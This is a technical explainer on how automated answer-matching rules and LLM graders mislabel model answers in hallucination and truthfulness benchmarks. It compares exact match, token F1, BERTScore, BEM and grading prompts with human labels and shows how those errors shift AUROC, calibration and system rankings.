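# Label noise from automated answer matching in truthfulness evaluations

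## How an answer becomes a label, and what the label is used for

Large language models sometimes give fluent but false answers to factual questions, which researchers call hallucinations. Some researchers measure how often a model answers truthfully. Others build detectors, which score each answer by how likely it is to be false. Both groups need to know which answers are actually false, but paying people to check tens of thousands of answers is slow and expensive. Most studies therefore use a program or a second language model to compare each answer with a reference answer stored in the dataset and label it correct or incorrect. Some labels are wrong, and this disagreement between the labels and the true correctness of the answers is called label noise.

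### From a question to a reported score

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses the question "Who wrote Hamlet?" as an example in its instructions to the grader. The reference answers are "William Shakespeare" and "Shakespeare". A model under study might answer "Shakespeare wrote it, around 1600." A grader can be a string-matching rule, a trained similarity model or an LLM. It takes in the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, and returns the label "correct" or "incorrect".

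Separately, a detector takes in the question and the answer. Depending on its type, it may also use the probabilities the model gave to each word, the model's internal activations, or several more answers sampled for the same question. It returns a score, such as 0.1 for an answer that looks safe. After a few thousand questions, the researchers have a label and a score for each answer. The figure they report, usually AUROC (explained below), measures how well the scores predict the labels. A calibration study works the same way but uses the model's confidence in each answer instead of a detector's score.

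Only the label depends on the reference answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write the detector's score as g(ŷ, x), a function of the answer ŷ and the question x, and the grader's verdict as h(ŷ, x, y), which also takes the reference y. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found the same division in five well-known detector papers, where the detectors use sampled answers or internal representations and the references are used only to build the labels. A bad reference can therefore distort a result only through the label.

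Many detectors are small classifiers fitted to a model's activations, so they need labelled answers for training as well as testing. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) train such classifiers on question-answering labels from GPT-5 mini, use a second set of those labels to pick the best training checkpoint and model layer, and test on a third. They warn that a classifier fitted this way could learn the grader's idiosyncrasies instead of factual error. Learning those idiosyncrasies would then raise the classifier's score on a test labelled by the same grader.

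### Strict and lenient errors

A grader makes a strict error when it rejects a correct answer and a lenient error when it accepts an incorrect one. The counts in this table come from a check by Fujikawa and Sato, who ran GPT-5 mini on answers from TruthfulQA, a human-labeled dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it incorrect |
|---|---|---|
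| **Answer is correct** | right label (897) | strict error (83) |
| **Answer is incorrect** | lenient error (4) | right label (869) |

The grader rejected 8.5% of the correct answers and accepted 0.5% of the incorrect ones, a difference that the overall agreement of 95.3% does not show. According to Fujikawa and Sato, the correct answers it rejected were typically hedged or incompletely phrased.

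The true error rate may be somewhat higher. When the grader marks an answer incorrect, it checks the answer again from its own knowledge, and the researchers discard the answer if the second verdict is "factual". This removed 147 of the initial 2,000 answers. If all 147 were in fact correct, the first pass alone had a strict error rate of about 20%. The same filter removed between 18% and 25% of the answers on SQuAD, one of the datasets in their main experiments, so the results leave out some of the hardest cases. The researchers also checked the grader only on TruthfulQA's answers, not on the ones their detectors were scored on, because labelling their own models' answers by hand was not feasible at the scale they needed.

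Most papers call these errors false positives and false negatives, but those names depend on which class the paper treats as positive. For Valjakka and colleagues, the positive class is "hallucinated", so a strict error is a false positive. In *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detection across several models, correct answers are in the positive class, so the same error would be a false negative. *CHORD* also counts abstentions such as "I don't know" as positive, while Li and colleagues exclude them from the evaluation. "Strict" and "lenient" describe what the grader did, so they mean the same thing under either convention.

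### AUROC, calibration and kappa

AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random incorrect answer as more suspect than a random correct one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Six answers are enough to see how it works:

| Answer | True correctness | Detector's score |
|---|---|---|
| A (the Hamlet answer) | correct | 0.1 |
| B | correct | 0.3 |
| C | incorrect | 0.4 |
| D | correct | 0.6 |
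| E | incorrect | 0.7 |
| F | incorrect | 0.9 |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the three incorrect ones gives nine pairs. The incorrect answer has the higher score in every pair except C against D, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the detector needs no cut-off between "safe" and "suspect".

If the grader marks A, the Hamlet answer, incorrect because the date is not in the reference, there are two "correct" and four "incorrect" answers, which make eight pairs. A is at the bottom of the ranking, so both of its pairs are now ordered wrongly, and the pair of C and D still is. The AUROC falls to 5/8, or 0.63, although the detector has not changed. If the grader had made the same error on D instead, all eight pairs would have been ordered correctly and the AUROC would have risen to 1. A wrong label can move the AUROC in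 either direction, though the changes here are exaggerated because there are only six answers.

Santilli and colleagues express the same point in symbols as AUROC = P(gᵢ < gⱼ | hᵢ = 1, hⱼ = 0), where h = 1 for a correct answer and h = 0 for an incorrect one. A study that lacks the true h uses the grader's label instead, so its reported AUROC is an estimate of the detector's real AUROC.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Among answers given with 80% confidence, for example, about 80% should be correct. A detector can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if all its probabilities are too high. The Brier score, a common summary, is the mean squared gap between the stated confidence and the label, counted as 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Lower is better. If the model is 90% confident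 in its Hamlet answer, the squared gap is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 with the right label and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 with a strict error.

Cohen's kappa measures how well two labellers agree after correcting for chance. If they agree on a share p of the answers, and would agree on a share q by chance given how often each uses each label, kappa is (p − q)/(1 − q). The correction matters when one class dominates. If 85% of the answers are correct, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the true labels 85% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

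The counts from Fujikawa and Sato give a kappa of about 0.91. Two people who independently labelled 300 answers for Valjakka and colleagues reached 0.81, which suggests that the human labels used as ground truth are somewhat noisy themselves. The two kappas come from different sets of answers, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 mini is better than a human annotator.

### Labelling rules in the detector literature

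The older detector papers mostly measure overlap between the answer and the reference. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that the two share in the same order. Token F1 scores the words they share in any order. Embedding similarity turns both texts into vectors and compares their directions. Researchers then choose a cut-off, the score an answer must reach to count as correct.

Researchers use different similarity measures and cut-offs to decide whether an answer is correct, as the survey by Valjakka and colleagues shows. Duan and colleagues (2024) accept an answer when ROUGE-L, or embedding similarity, is above 0.5. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024) use ROUGE-L above 0.3, although Santilli and colleagues list cut-offs from 0.1 to 1.0 for the same paper. Chen and colleagues (2024) report one set of results with ROUGE-L above 0.5 and another with embedding similarity above 0.9. Yin and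 colleagues (2024) use ROUGE-L above 0.5 in their main experiments and try 0.3 as a sensitivity check.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 as a detector that measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, and Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed it further. Santilli and colleagues list the 2024 work as using a token F1 above 0.3 to label an answer correct. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues instead used GPT-4 to judge whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one. Valjakka and colleagues class all these rules as tests of faithfulness to the reference, not of factual correctness, because none requires evidence beyond the reference.

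Human labels are rare in this literature. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) tabulates the evaluation protocols of 14 papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the eleven that involve question answering, five use ROUGE, five use an LLM grader (two of them alongside F1), and one uses F1 alone. The only two papers listed with human labels deal with translation and fact verification. The table leaves out that Farquhar and colleagues also labelled the individual claims in a set of generated biographies by hand.

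How good were the rules? Santilli and colleagues had four people label each of 450 answers and computed the kappa between each person and each rule:

| Grader | Cut-off | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.5 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.3 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.9 | 0 |
| LLM grader | none | 0.80–0.85 |
| Another person | none | 0.83–0.86 |

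A badly placed cut-off can give nearly every answer the same label, which makes agreement beyond chance impossible. Santilli and colleagues found that the best cut-off varies with the task and depends heavily on how wordy the answers are, so 0.5 may have worked better on less wordy answers than theirs. The zeros therefore don't show that every earlier paper's labels were worthless, but a cut-off borrowed from an earlier paper is hard to trust without a fresh check.

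### What papers of 2026 do

By 2026, LLM graders are common, and papers that use them often explicitly reject string matching. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer will be correct. It uses GPT-4o to label the answers, on the grounds that equivalent answers can differ in wording and that a model reasoning at length may mention the right answer before giving a wrong one. The grading prompt accepts an answer if it has the same meaning as the reference "without introducing incorrect, conflicting, or extra information". Read literally, that rules out the Hamlet answer, because the date is extra information.

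Bhatnagar and colleagues report that their method had the best AUROC in 10 of 12 settings, with gains of up to 13 points over earlier methods. They report no human check of the labels used to train and test the network. They suggest that their results can be viewed as a lower bound, because the labels also count errors their method was not built to catch, such as slips in reasoning. That argument assumes the labels are accurate, but errors in the labels could have raised the scores as well as lowered them.

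Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to label each answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention" by comparing it with a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset has them, known wrong ones. They describe the labels as reference-grounded and not human-certified, and warn that a correct answer missing from the references may be hard to label. They report no comparison with human labels in their account of the labelling procedure.

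On Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models tested, detectors that use only text average an AUROC of 66.07 (on a scale of 100), those that use word probabilities 66.47, and those that use internal states 65.91. The confidence intervals that Li and colleagues give for individual detectors account for the limited number of test answers but, as they note, not for variation in the labelling. This seems a real gap, given how close some of the results are.

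Other papers of the same year did check, usually on a small sample:

- Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, replaced BLEURT, a trained similarity model that performs poorly on Arabic, with GPT-4o. An appendix to the paper covers how they evaluated GPT-4o's labels.
- *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) includes a manual check of GPT-4's verdicts on 100 random prompts. It reports accuracy together with Gwet's AC1, another measure of agreement corrected for chance.
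- In *HIVE* (2026), a paper on detection in diffusion language models, human auditors went through 120 automatic labels and agreed with 92.5% of them. That leaves nine wrong labels, too few to pin down the strict and lenient error rates separately.

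## String matching and alias lists

Some evaluations still use string matching instead of LLM graders. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) scores answers to TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, by exact match and token F1 alone, and *BOS Summary* (2026) uses the same two measures on QuAC, a set of questions asked in dialogue. String matching compares words without regard to meaning, so its errors depend on how it treats extra words, missing words and different words for the same thing.

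### Exact match and containment

The usual definition of exact match comes from *SQuAD* (2016), a reading comprehension dataset. The scoring program normalises the answer and every reference by lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. It then marks the answer correct if it is identical to any reference. If the only reference is "Shakespeare", the answer "Shakespeare." is marked correct, but "Shakespeare wrote it, around 1600." is marked wrong because it normalises to "shakespeare wrote it around 1600".

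Normalisation removes typographic differences and little else. Human testers for *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, lost marks for typing "0" where the reference was "zero". On SQuAD, one person's answers matched other people's answers to the same questions only 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough".

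Normalisation can also cause a lenient error. If the reference is "vitamin A", the program strips the "A" as if it were an article, so the answer "vitamin" matches.

Containment is a looser test that accepts an answer if a normalised reference appears anywhere inside it, so the long Hamlet answer passes. It ignores the surrounding words, so "Shakespeare or Marlowe" and "Christopher Marlowe, not Shakespeare" also pass. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example using the question of who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. An answer that calls Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald close friends, and then names a book by Hemingway, contains the reference without answering the question.

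Containment can still reject a correct answer that is in a different format from the reference. The reference "8 September 2010" does not appear in "released on September 8, 2010", so the rule marks the answer wrong.

### Token F1, ROUGE-L and the length of the answer

Token F1 gives partial credit. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). With several references, the program keeps the highest score. ROUGE-L uses the same formula but counts only shared words that come in the same order. The two dates above, compared alone, have a token F1 of 1 and a ROUGE-L of 0.67.

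Here is what the rules do with five answers to "Who wrote Hamlet?", given the references "William Shakespeare" and "Shakespeare":

| Answer | True correctness | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare. | correct | accepts | accepts | 1.00 |
| The play Hamlet was written by William Shakespeare. | correct | rejects | accepts | 0.44 |
| Shakespeare wrote it, around 1600. | correct | rejects | accepts | 0.33 |
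| Christopher Marlowe, not Shakespeare. | incorrect | rejects | accepts | 0.40 |
| William Wordsworth | incorrect | rejects | rejects | 0.50 |

No token F1 cut-off separates the correct answers from the incorrect ones. "William Wordsworth" is incorrect but scores higher than two of the correct answers because it is short and shares a first name with the reference.

The effect of length is easy to work out. Suppose the reference is a single word and a correct answer contains it among n words. Precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so

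F1 = 2 × (1/n) / (1/n + 1) = 2/(n + 1).

The score is 0.5 for a three-word answer, 0.4 for four words, 0.33 for five and 0.29 for six. With a cut-off of 0.3, correct answers of six or more words fail. With a cut-off of 0.5, correct answers of four or more words fail, and a three-word answer passes only if the rule is "at least 0.5" rather than "above 0.5".

Longer answers can pass when the reference is longer. If all k words of the reference appear in order in an n-word answer, F1 is 2k/(n + k). A cut-off of 0.3 then allows an answer about 5.7 times as long as the reference, and a cut-off of 0.5 allows one three times as long. Chat models often write much longer answers than these limits allow. The answers that Wang and colleagues collected from GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 averaged 31 to 42 tokens (words or pieces of words), and those from Bing Chat about 50. A correct 40-word answer that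 contains the whole reference passes the 0.3 cut-off only if the reference has at least eight words.

For this kind of answer, the cut-off effectively limits length, which helps explain why agreement with human labels varies so much with the cut-off. When Santilli and colleagues lowered the ROUGE-L cut-off from 0.3 to 0.1, kappa rose from about 0.2 to 0.45–0.47. Lowering the cut-off for embedding similarity from 0.9 to 0.4 raised kappa from 0 to 0.47–0.50. The best ROUGE-L cut-off also differed between TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Labels that depend on length can also change how detectors rank, as explained below.

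The best word-overlap rule that Santilli and colleagues tested was ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1, which had a kappa of 0.71–0.75 with human labels. The rule ignores precision, so it accepts an answer of any length that contains every word of the reference in the right order. This is close to containment and has the same weakness, because a model can pass by listing several candidate answers, as Santilli and colleagues point out.

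### Where alias lists come from and what they add

All these rules take the best result over the available references, so a longer list of references means fewer strict errors. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has unusually long lists. Its roughly 95,000 question-answer pairs come from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. In a sample of 200 pairs, 92.85% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. For such answers, the dataset also accepts Wikipedia's alternative names. Numerical and free-form answers get a single reference.

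Alias lists can be broad enough to include misspellings. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows a list for Cleveland that includes "Clevelnad".

In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) measured how much aliases help. For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases. For SQuAD and Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries, they added all the aliases listed for each reference answer in Freebase, a large knowledge base. They then read 50 answers per dataset that exact match accepted only with the aliases.

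| Dataset | References per question | Exact match score | Correct among 50 newly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% → 54.7% | 50 |
| Natural Questions | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% → 36.4% | 48 |
| SQuAD | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% → 19.6% | 47 |

Adding aliases typically helps with answers like "Tim Cook", which doesn't match the original NQ list because the only reference there is "Timothy Donald Cook". Some aliases are wrong, such as "France" for "Paris" in a SQuAD question about a city in France, but the hand check suggests that these let few wrong answers through. The gain also depends on the source of the aliases. On TriviaQA, Wikipedia aliases raised one model's score from 49.3% to 54.1%, while Freebase aliases raised it only to 51.8%.

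The 1.5-point gain on NQ looks small next to the number of correct answers that exact match rejects. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) manually checked 12 systems' answers to 301 NQ questions. One of the systems, DPR, uses the same retriever as the system Si and colleagues tested. DPR's accuracy rose from 45.9% under exact match to 58.8% under human judgment, a gap of 12.9 points. The questions and trained models differ between the two studies, so the comparison is rough, but aliases seem to close only a small part of the gap.

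### Correct answers that exact match rejects

Kamalloo and colleagues did the labelling themselves. Two annotators saw only the question and the answer, without knowing which system had produced it, and could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 distinct answers, and a third annotator decided those. The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected, and the researchers sorted these by cause:

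| Cause of the mismatch | Share of the 493 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" |
| The question has many valid answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as a government monopoly, missing from the references |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | when the next episode of a series airs |

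The first row covers several kinds of mismatch. Different names for the same entity, which alias lists handle best, make up only 9.3% of the 493 answers. Another 10.1% are explanatory sentences that contain the reference word for word, so containment would accept them. A further 11.4% add or drop a few words, and containment would accept some of these.

The second row is harder to fix. No list of alternative wordings would include the Postal Service, because it is not another name for any other government monopoly. Someone would have to list every valid answer, which may be impossible for an open-ended question.

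Joshi and colleagues had seen milder versions of the same problems when they released TriviaQA. Of 100 predictions that exact match rejected, three were valid answers missing from the list, and 12 were partly correct, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars". Their model copied short phrases from documents, which allows less variation than free writing.

How much exact match distorts a model's score depends heavily on how the model writes its answers. When Kamalloo and colleagues gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model, only the question, it scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human judgment. With 64 example questions and answers in the prompt, it scored 33.9% and 75.8%. The examples raised the exact-match score by 21.3 points but the human-judged score by only 4.4. Most of the exact-match gain probably came from format, since the examples show the model how short an answer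 should be.

Exact match would mark 87.4% of the first set of answers incorrect, while people rejected only 28.6%. In a detector study that used exact match labels, about two thirds of the answers in the "incorrect" class would be correct, even if exact match accepted no wrong answers.

### Changes in system rankings

*Quasar* describes its metrics as "far from perfect" but suggests that comparisons between systems may still be meaningful. They would be if the matching rules underestimated every system by about the same amount. Kamalloo and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Exact match had a tau of 0.23 with the human ranking of the 12 systems, and token F1 had 0.37.

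Two of the 12 systems, both versions of InstructGPT, account for much of this. Without them, tau recomputed from the published accuracies is about 0.66 for exact match. The other ten systems were all trained on question-answering data with short answers, so exact match is unfair to them in similar ways. *Quasar*'s suggestion works fairly well for systems that write alike but fails when their styles differ.

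Wang and colleagues ran a larger comparison for their dataset EVOUNA. They collected answers from five systems to 3,020 NQ questions and 1,938 TriviaQA questions. They had first removed malformed references and questions whose answers change over time, but they kept references with plain factual errors. They labelled each answer by hand against the references, ignoring any explanation after the direct answer. When a second person labelled 500 answers from each subset, kappa was 0.86–0.92 on NQ and 0.97–1.00 on TriviaQA.

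The table shows the percentage of answers marked correct. The string-matching columns use exact match for FiD, an older system with short answers, and containment for the four chat and language models, because their answers are too long for exact match.

| System | NQ, string matching | NQ, human | TriviaQA, string matching | TriviaQA, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |
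| ChatGPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.45 |
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |

These figures show only one difference between the two rankings, which Wang and colleagues say "diverge significantly". On NQ, ChatGPT-3.5 scores 4.1 points above FiD when people judge the answers and 1.3 points below it under string matching. On TriviaQA, both methods give the same order. The difference in matching rules does not explain the swap on NQ, because containment accepts every answer that exact match accepts, so using it for FiD could not have lowered FiD's score.

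Another table in the same paper gives different human accuracies, for example 70.3% instead of 65.5% for GPT-3.5 on NQ, and a ranking that differs more. The figures shown here are probably the right ones, because they fit the precision and recall that Wang and colleagues report for string matching.

### BERTScore, BEM and PEDANTS

Some researchers replaced word overlap with small trained models. BERTScore uses BERT, an early language model, to turn each token into a vector that reflects its context. It matches each token in one text to the most similar token in the other, averages these similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages into an F1 score. Synonyms therefore count as near matches, but so can the names of two different people, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. Evaluators also still have to choose a cut-off above which an answer counts as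 correct.

Wang and colleagues used a BERTScore cut-off of 0.5. Their counts on the NQ part of EVOUNA imply that BERTScore accepted 52% of the incorrect answers and rejected 20% of the correct ones. They describe adding the question to both texts before comparing them. This may explain some of the wrongly accepted answers, because even a wrong answer then shares many words with the reference. Santilli and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.8 on their own data and got a kappa of 0.13–0.16.

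*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) introduced BEM, a BERT model trained on human decisions about whether two answers to a question are equivalent. Given the question, BEM compares the answer with one reference at a time, and the answer passes if it matches any of them. In the audit by Kamalloo and colleagues, BEM rejected only 217 of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, and its tau with the human ranking was 0.70. It did worse on long answers. BEM accepted 18 of 47 InstructGPT answers that people had rejected and that contained unsupported claims.

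*PEDANTS* (2024) describes a grader that needs less compute and is built from simple statistical classifiers (logistic regression). One predicts the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and another predicts which of seven rules for correctness applies. Their outputs help decide whether the answer is correct. When checked against human labels, the grader handled aliases well but did poorly on dates and on answers with irrelevant information.

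### Strict and lenient errors by grader

Feng and colleagues tested five of these graders on the same answers while evaluating their own grader, FactForm. The strict error here is the average amount by which a grader's score falls short of 1 on correct answers, and the lenient error is its average score on incorrect ones. For exact match and containment, which give only 0 or 1, these are error rates.

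| Grader | Strict error | Lenient error | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |

The strict errors are higher than most studies should expect because of how Feng and colleagues chose and labelled the answers. They drew 998 answers from EVOUNA in nearly equal numbers for each combination of dataset, system and EVOUNA label. EVOUNA therefore marks about half the sample incorrect, a far larger share than in the full dataset. Their annotators, who looked up the facts without seeing the references, judged about 30% of those answers correct. String matching is unlikely to accept these answers, since a person comparing them with the references had already rejected them. Four of the five systems also write long answers,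 which exact match almost always rejects.

The figures are lower in other samples. In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues told two models to give only a concise answer. Exact match rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the 26 incorrect ones. Containment rejected 19 of the correct answers (17%) and accepted two of the incorrect ones. On the NQ part of EVOUNA, with the original labels, the mix of exact match and containment rejected about 20% of the correct answers and accepted about 4% of the incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, which has long alias lists, it rejected only 9–10% of the correct answers.

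The errors vary more in size than in direction. String matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. BEM and PEDANTS do this less often but accept many wrong answers, which is a serious fault in a study of false answers. In the sample above, plain containment had a lower average error than either.

### The case for string matching

String matching costs almost nothing and gives the same labels on every run. Anyone with the references and the code can reproduce the labels years later, which may be impossible with a commercial LLM if its provider changes or withdraws it.

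String matching also works better when people write the reference answers with matching in mind. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven systems on CuratedTREC, a dataset of 444 questions whose references are patterns that cover several ways of writing the same answer. Matching against these patterns ranked the systems in the same order as human judgment, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. It still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

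The best argument for exact match is that the answers it accepts are rarely wrong. For FiD's short answers, people agreed with 99.6% of its "correct" labels on NQ and all of them on TriviaQA. They compared answers with the same references, so high agreement is unsurprising, but the lenient error in the table above is also low, at 0.010, and it comes from annotators who checked the facts independently.

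A "correct" label from exact match is therefore fairly safe, while an "incorrect" label means little if the answers are long. Exact match can sensibly serve as a first pass that accepts matching answers and sends only the rest to a slower grader or a person. A wrong answer would then get through the first pass only if it matched a faulty reference or if normalisation had removed something that mattered.

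## LLM graders and the criterion in their prompts

An LLM grader can accept "the Bard of Avon" as the author of *Hamlet* without an alias list. But it needs instructions about what counts as correct, and some prompts use a criterion other than whether the answer is true.

### What the grader receives and returns

An LLM grader's prompt contains the grading rules and often a few worked examples. The grader returns its label in a fixed format that a program can read.

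Feng and colleagues compared three grading formats, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the grader on the 998 EVOUNA answers described above. A plain correct-or-incorrect grader had a strict error of 0.198 and a lenient error of 0.027. Graders that used a five-point scale or a score from 0 to 1 had lower strict errors (0.161 and 0.169) but higher lenient errors (0.071 and 0.062). All three had an average error of 0.11 to 0.12, compared with 0.17 for containment. They still rejected many correct answers, and in the researchers' development data most such rejections came from incomplete references.

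A two-way label has no category for "I don't know", so SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions that OpenAI released in 2024, uses three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Researchers report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. The headline score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two.

The third grade, "not attempted", can affect which model looks more truthful. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of them correctly and GPT-4o answered 34.4%. But Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions. Of the questions each model attempted, Claude Opus 4 got 54.1% right and GPT-4o got 35.5%.

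Earlier work on LLM graders focused mostly on the grader's capability. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) compared graders of many sizes with human labels on TriviaQA answers. Only the largest graders came reasonably close, and the accuracy they gave a model could still be off by up to 5 points. But even a strong model can grade very badly if its prompt gives it the wrong criterion.

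### Reference faithfulness and factual correctness

Under reference faithfulness, the reference must support everything in the answer. Under factual correctness, nothing in the answer may be false, whether or not the reference mentions it. Valjakka and colleagues define both by splitting an answer a into claims and comparing each claim with the references R. A value of 1 means that the answer fails:

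- y_faith(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim that R does not support.
- y_fact(a, R) = 1 if a contains any claim that R contradicts, or any specific, checkable claim that is false.

Dates, names and numbers are specific and checkable. The two criteria differ on claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. For example, if the reference is "Shakespeare", it can't be used to check a claim about when he wrote the play.

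The table applies both criteria to the four cases that Valjakka and colleagues distinguish. The last column shows the grades the same answers would get under the SimpleQA Verified grading prompt.

| Answer to "Who wrote Hamlet?" | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare. | accepts | accepts | correct |
| Christopher Marlowe. | rejects | rejects | incorrect |
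| Shakespeare wrote it in 1887. | rejects | rejects | correct |
| Shakespeare wrote it, around 1600. | rejects | accepts | correct |

Of the answers in the table, only the correct answer with a true addition gets different labels under faithfulness and factual correctness. The SimpleQA Verified prompt follows neither criterion. It grades only the direct answer and ignores anything else that does not contradict the reference, so the false date in the third row does not affect the grade. If a detector flags that answer, a study that uses these labels will count the flag as a mistake.

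Under the factual correctness criterion, an answer can pass without being right. For example, "I am not sure" passes because it makes no false claim. Any answer that contradicts the reference fails, so a true answer fails if the reference is wrong.

Faithfulness is often the right criterion when a model summarises a document or answers from retrieved text. Valjakka and colleagues object only to using it to measure factual correctness on open questions with short reference answers. Bhatnagar and colleagues come close to using it this way, with a prompt that rules out "extra information".

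### Seven graders on 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much the criterion matters. They drew 300 questions in nearly equal numbers from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question, for 900 answers in total.

One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, checking them first against the reference and then using outside sources for claims the reference did not settle. A second annotator labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271, which gives the kappa of 0.81 mentioned earlier. The first annotator found false claims in 401 answers and none in the other 499.

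Seven LLM graders then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defines a hallucination as any claim "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer" and forbids outside knowledge. The correctness prompt includes the rule that additional correct details are not hallucinations, and a short decision tree covering whether the answer matches the reference, conflicts with it, is a refusal or contains a false detail.

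The two strongest graders responded very differently to the change of prompt. The table shows their kappa with the first annotator for each model's answers:

| Grader and prompt | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 0.306 | 0.240 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5.4, correctness | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 0.712 | 0.740 | 0.693 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.706 |

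Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. This made its labels almost useless for measuring factual correctness, while Claude Opus 4.7's labels were nearly as good as they were under the correctness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues do not identify the cause. GPT-5.4 may have applied the rule as written while Claude Opus 4.7 read it more loosely. If so, GPT-5.4 did badly because it followed the prompt closely, and a more capable grader would not necessarily do better.

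The error rates below combine the published counts for all three sets of answers, except that the rates for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B exclude each model's grading of its own answers.

| Grader | Strict error, faithfulness prompt | Lenient error, faithfulness prompt | Strict error, correctness prompt | Lenient error, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 1% | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 4% | 12% | 16% |
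| GPT-5 nano | 34% | 12% | 13% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17% | 11% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 12% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36% | 16% | 12% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B | 47% | 27% | 4% | 66% |

With the correctness prompt, every grader made fewer strict errors and more lenient ones. This looks like an improvement for the four commercial models, since their strict errors mostly fell by much more than their lenient errors rose. The benefit is less clear for the small open models. Llama-3-8B accepted two thirds of the incorrect answers under the correctness prompt, and its kappa on Mistral's answers fell from 0.278 to 0.218.

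All seven graders had passed a check of the correctness prompt on six simple cases, including a correct answer with an added true statement. Llama-3-8B could follow the rule on these easy examples and still fail on real answers, so a few invented test cases are not enough to validate a grader.

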